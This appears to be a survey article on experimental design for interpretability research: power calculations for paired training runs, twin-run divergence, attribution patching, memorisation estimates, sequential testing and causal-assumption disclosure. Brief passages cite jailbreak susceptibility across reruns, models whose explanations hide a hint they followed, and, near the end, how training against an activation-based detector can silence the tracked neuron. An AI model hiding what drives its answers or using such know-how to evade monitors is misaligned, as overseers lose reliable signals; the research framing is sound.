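To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, the researcher needs:

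- unrelated runs: n per arm = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / Δ²
- twin runs: n pairs = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²(1 − ρ) / Δ²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, and the 0.84 comes from the power, which is the 80% chance of detection. ρ is the correlation between the results of twins. The first formula gives about 63 runs per arm, or 126 in total. With ρ = 0.75, the second gives about 16 pairs, or 32 runs. If the unaltered twins already exist, the 16 altered runs require 1.9 × 10^21 operations. Both formulas use a normal approximation, and a t-test would need about 64 runs per arm or 18 pairs.

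Pairing helps because random variation that affects both runs in a pair equally cancels when the researcher subtracts their results. If the correlation between paired results (ρ) is 0.9, seven pairs would be enough, but at ρ = 0 the researcher would need 63 pairs, so pairing would not reduce the number of runs. Effect size matters even more, since halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed.

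The same arithmetic helps in interpreting null results. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each strength of their selectivity penalty, which was more than enough to detect a gain of two points. But if accuracy varied by 0.5 points between seeds, an unpaired comparison of that size would often miss differences below about 0.44 points.

### Why twins drift apart

Twins' final accuracies are correlated only if something the twins share still affects the result. Suppose part of a run's final accuracy depends on the seed, which twins share, and has variance s², while the rest depends on tiny details of the training path and has variance r². Then the correlation between twins is ρ = s²/(s² + r²), which approaches zero as r² grows.

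A tiny change can affect where training ends up because the loss may have a ridge between two valleys. Take a single weight w with a loss of ¼(w² − 1)², which has valleys at 1 and −1 and a ridge at 0. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent changes w to w + 0.1(w − w³). If two runs start at 0.001 and −0.001, the gap between them grows by about 10% per step at first, and they end up in different valleys. Once two runs are near the bottom of the same valley, the gap between them shrinks by about 20% per step, so a change that would have been decisive early on can be harmless later.

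Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested this by training two copies of an image classifier with all other randomness removed, slightly changing the weights of one copy at a chosen moment. They then mixed the weights of the two finished networks in different proportions. If the mixtures have a higher loss than the networks themselves, an increase called a barrier, the networks have settled in different valleys. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to create a barrier. The same changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of training, and halfway through, only very large changes had any effect. The gap between the networks did not keep growing exponentially, so the ridge example describes only how they can begin to diverge.

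Training runs that share a seed may still differ, because graphics processors can round numbers slightly differently each time. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, when this rounding was not strictly controlled, models pretrained again from the same seed were barely more alike in which jailbreaks worked on them than models from different seeds.

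If you branch late, each branch takes less compute and twins have less opportunity to diverge, but you can't test the effect of an early event.

### One altered row of text

What difference does a single training example make? Researchers usually estimate this, but Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured it. They pretrained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, using eight seeds and four conditions. At step 200 of 9,536, they changed one of the 256 rows of text in a single batch. Depending on the condition, the new row contained:

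- a passage about Jimmie Nicol, who briefly stood in for Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer
- a similar passage about Gizmo Harrington, an invented Beatles pianist
- random characters.

In the fourth condition, the row stayed as it was. The four runs with each seed were bit-for-bit identical up to that step. Each run processed 2.5 billion tokens and took 9.8 hours. By the rule of thumb, all 32 runs together took about 6 × 10^19 operations, half as many as one run of the billion-parameter model above.

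Speck and Shepard tested whether each model had learned its passage by comparing it with the model from the same seed that had seen the other passage. Fifty steps after the change, in all eight seeds, the model that had seen a passage predicted it better than the other model did. The average advantage was 0.044 nats (a unit of prediction loss) for Nicol and 0.039 for Harrington. By the end of training, the differences were −0.009 and +0.010, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

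The evidence for fading is stronger for Harrington than for Nicol. At the end of training, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.025 nats for Harrington, so it would probably have found the original effect of 0.039 nats if it had persisted. For Nicol, an effect had to be 0.079 nats to have the same chance of detection, so the experiment could easily have missed the original effect of 0.044 nats even if it had not faded. Speck and Shepard added these measurements after they had the main results, so the measurements are exploratory.

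The choice of comparison also mattered. The altered rows all contained the same new text around the passage, so comparing an altered run with its unaltered counterpart mixed the effect of the passage with other effects. At the end of training, the largest apparent effect in these comparisons was on a passage the model had never seen.

Meanwhile, the weights of altered and unaltered twins kept moving apart. By the end, they were 44% as far apart as the weights of models from different seeds, but the barrier between the twins was only 3% as high. A large change in weights is therefore poor evidence of a large change in behaviour.

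Pairing by seed added almost no precision on the main planned measure, the barrier between each altered model and its unaltered twin. Across seeds, the barrier's standard deviation was 0.024 for Nicol and 0.016 for Harrington. If the two barriers were independent, their difference would have a standard deviation of 0.0286. The actual figure was 0.0277, which implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.07. Measures such as accuracy could still be more correlated, because each barrier is already a comparison with a twin. But the low correlation here is a good reason to estimate ρ in a pilot before planning an experiment around a value such as 0.75.

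Speck and Shepard would spend any further budget on new pairs of passages instead of new seeds. With one pair, they could not separate the effect of a passage being true from the effect of its subject appearing elsewhere in the training data. More generally, extra seeds make an answer more precise but don't show whether it holds for other examples.

### Smaller models and public runs

Using a smaller model is often the simplest way to save money. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, training compute grows with the square of the model's size. Training a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens costs one hundredth as much as training the billion-parameter model, so 50 pairs of small runs cost the same as one large run.

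Small networks may develop differently from larger ones. For example, the early rise in class selectivity was smaller and less widespread in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 than in ResNet-50. A result that is stable across several network sizes is a much better basis for predictions about a larger model than a result from one small network.

Using public collections of training runs takes even less compute. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to the public Pythia models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. Researchers can use these runs to check whether a neuron-level finding recurs across seeds, or whether a property of the random initial weights predicts an outcome. But ten seeds are few for testing such a prediction, because a correlation across ten runs must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, even when the researcher tests only one property.

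### Estimating an ablation sweep from gradients

In a trained network, a method called attribution patching can replace most of an ablation sweep. It estimates the effect of changing a neuron's activation from a to a′ as:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × (slope of the output with respect to a)

One backward pass gives the slopes for all neurons. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) estimated the effects of many connections between components with only two forward passes and one backward pass. For 100 prompts in the billion-parameter model, this method takes about 8 × 10^13 operations, roughly 1/33,000 of the number in the full sweep.

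The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from a to a′. Suppose neuron c always outputs 5 and feeds a later neuron that computes max(0, x + c − 5). If x is 0.6, the later neuron outputs 0.6 and the slope with respect to c is 1, so the estimated drop from setting c to zero is 5. The true drop is 0.6, because the output can't go below zero.

Real effects can also go undetected. *AtP* (2024) describes cases in which the gradient from a neuron's direct effect on the output nearly cancels the gradient from its effect through later layers.

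In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) reduce such errors by also measuring the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. Suppose the output is a², and a changes from 1 to 3. The slope at 1 is 2, so the simple estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, but the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. Their correction adds half the curvature times the squared change, ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which gives exactly 8. The reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the simple estimate. Here it is 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate. A researcher can then correct the estimates only for components with high scores.

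This correction would not help with neuron c, where the curvature is zero because the slope is constant up to the cut-off. Zhang and Wang also divide large changes into smaller steps and measure the slope again at each step. With five steps, the estimate for c improves from −5 to −1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82%.

A few real interventions can also correct many estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched 256 neurons per layer in Gemma-2-9B. Some of these neurons formed a representative sample, and the rest were those with the largest estimated effects. If the estimates in the sample were typically 0.1 too low, for example, the researchers added 0.1 to the estimates for all unpatched neurons. Across three tasks, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26%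 compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimated effects.

Even a perfect version of these methods would replace only experiments on the trained network, not reruns of its training.

### Estimating a rerun without training again

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate how a model would have turned out if training had skipped a stage, such as one round of fine-tuning. They start with the change that the stage made to the weights and estimate how each later step would have enlarged or reduced it. For a single weight and plain gradient descent, the rule is:

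difference after the step ≈ (1 − ηh) × difference before it

Here η is the step size and h is the curvature of the loss. The difference grows where the curvature is negative, as on a ridge.

To check the method, they retrained models without the stage in question. The correlation between estimated and real effects across test examples ranged from 0.55 to 0.98 on photographs of faces, online comments and chest X-rays. A high correlation means the method ranks the examples well, but its estimates of the size of the effect could still be wrong.

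The team's upper bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of remaining training steps. If it grows by 0.1% per step, it increases about 2.7-fold over 1,000 steps and 22,000-fold over 10,000. The estimates are therefore most trustworthy for late stages of training, which also take the least compute to rerun. The method needs detailed records of the original training, and the team leaves open whether it can scale to large models.

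Economists often face a similar problem, because they can't rerun history. One of their methods, difference-in-differences, compares how much a treated group changed with how much an untreated group changed over the same period. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used it to measure how much training on a text improves a model's predictions of that same text:

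effect = (change for trained texts) − (change for held-out texts)

Suppose the average log-probability of the texts in one batch rises from −300 just before the model trains on them to −280 at a later checkpoint. Over the same period, the average for held-out texts rises from −302 to −290. The model improved by 12 on texts it had not seen, so the estimated effect of training on the batch is 20 − 12 = 8.

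This is correct if the trained texts would otherwise have improved as much as the held-out ones, and if training on a text has no effect before it happens. Both assumptions are plausible when the order of the texts is random. Lesci and colleagues could therefore study existing Pythia models without training any themselves, using 14,300 training texts, 2,000 held-out texts and 96 checkpoints. Larger models memorized more and for longer. Many texts lost their advantage by the end of the first pass through the data, and the texts trained on most recently kept the most of it, which fits the fading that Speck and Shepard measured. The memorization pattern in the 410-million-parameter model predicted the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model well, but models with 70 and 160 million parameters were less useful for predicting it.

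The method gives average effects for groups of texts, not the effect of any one text. It would also be hard to apply to neurons. A researcher could compare neurons that became class-selective at step 1,000 with neurons that didn't, but the neurons wouldn't have been assigned to those groups at random. Neurons in one network also learn from the same error, so a change in one group affects the other, which then can't serve as an untreated comparison group.

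### When can an experiment stop?

Researchers often look at results as they come in and stop when an effect appears. If they run an ordinary test at the 5% level at each of five equally spaced points, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes using confidence intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. One version works like a series of bets. For each possible value m of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against m:

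money after the bet = money before × (1 + λ(score − m))

Each intervention's score lies between 0 and 1, and the gambler chooses the stake λ before seeing the score. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of *ever* multiplying the money by 20. The researcher can therefore reject any m as soon as the gambler, betting against it, multiplies the money by 20.

Asiaee used the betting method to test a circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing the right name. The test was whether restoring the circuit's activations recovered, on average, at least 90% of the model's normal preference. The betting method confirmed that it did after 102 interventions, while a simpler method that ignores how little the scores vary needed 1,875.

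The guarantee covers one quantity chosen in advance. A researcher who scans thousands of neurons and reports the best one still has to correct for the search. Asiaee also points out that the method can give a reliable estimate of the wrong quantity. For example, setting neuron c to zero gives a misleading result, and running more trials only makes that result more precise.

### A control that repeats the whole search

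The usual control for an ablation is to remove the same number of randomly chosen neurons, but one random set may not be typical. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that one random set was enough in most of its experiments on attention heads, because removing it had little effect. In Pythia 1B, however, removing random heads had a large effect that depended heavily on which heads were drawn. The paper recommends at least five random draws in such cases.

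Testing even many random sets doesn't show what the search itself contributes. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a one-sentence hint claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. The hint made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that answer, although their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. To test whether the explanations still depended on the hint, Eftekharizadeh searched for directions in the activations that encoded it, then edited the activations along them.

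In one model, editing along the directions found by the search changed the explanation readout more than editing along random directions with realistic geometry, which would usually count as success. But when Eftekharizadeh repeated the whole search with scrambled labels, the resulting directions still produced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of it didn't depend on having found the hint. The paper proposes requiring such a control to reproduce clearly less than half of the effect. A result that fails this test counts as "not established", not as evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

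A researcher could apply the same control to hallucination neurons by shuffling the labels for right and wrong answers, rerunning the L1 selection, and suppressing the neurons it picks. Unlike suppressing a random set, this would account for any tendency of the method to select neurons with large weights. The researcher should also check how much each edit changes the activations. Eftekharizadeh found that edits along directions of equal length could differ in size, which made the one result that passed the test hard to interpret. Repeating a search and an ablation takes far less compute than pretraining, so there is little excuse for leaving this control out.

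### Should papers have to state their assumptions?

In May 2026, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, proposed a standard that requires no extra computing at all. An identification assumption is a condition that has to hold for a measured number to equal the causal effect that a paper claims. With activation patching, for example, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't open a pathway the network normally leaves unused. Papers that make causal claims would have to:

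1. say in the abstract whether a claim is causal
2. name the strategy that supports it
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section
4. test each core assumption, show how the result changes without it, or say what finding would count against it
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

The claim that suppressing certain neurons reduces hallucination depends on assuming that zero is a reasonable replacement value, that the model doesn't give fewer wrong answers simply because it refuses more often, and that suppressing other neurons with equally large contributions wouldn't have the same effect. Writing down these assumptions would have shown which controls were missing.

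Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None of the ten directly tested its assumptions in a way that could have refuted them. Five presented a measure such as circuit faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions behind that claim. In a second audit of 30 papers, two coders again found no sections on identification assumptions.

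The second audit adds little, however, because its coders saw only abstracts and basic information such as the title and venue, so they couldn't tell whether the full paper had an assumptions section. They also agreed only weakly on how well papers disclosed their assumptions (0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The first audit had one coder and a hand-picked sample, so neither audit gives a reliable estimate of how common the problem is.

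The case for disclosure doesn't depend on those counts. The dispute over subspace patching was largely about an unstated assumption, whether a successful patch has to use the network's normal pathway. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors may fill the section with standard phrases, and ask reviewers to look for assumptions that a result could contradict.

### When prediction is enough

Someone building a hallucination detector could object that the detector needs only stable predictions, not causal evidence. Lin and Liu discuss a similar view, that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science, and reply that their rules apply only to papers that use causal language. The objection is right about detection. Neuron A, which tracks the anger in a message but has no effect on the output, is as good an anger detector as neuron B, which does affect the output.

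This holds as long as the inputs resemble those used to test the detector, the network stays the same, and nobody uses the readings to change the network. A correlation may disappear when the inputs change. For example, Vaddi and Vaddi's hallucination classifiers did much worse outside the domain they were trained on. Causal evidence from that domain would not have guaranteed success in others either, so the remedy is to test the detector on the inputs it will receive.

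Further training is a more serious problem. The output doesn't depend on A, so A could stop tracking anger without making the network's answers any worse. If a developer trains the network to lower the detector's readings, the training can turn A off without changing any answers. A detector that reads B is only slightly harder to evade, because training could halve B's activation and double its output weight.

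A detector therefore needs retesting after every model update, whether or not its neurons are causal. For a test with 1,000 labelled prompts of 100 tokens each, the forward passes take about 2 × 10^14 operations, or one 600,000th of the number used to train the billion-parameter model. Collecting reliable labels will usually cost more than the computing.
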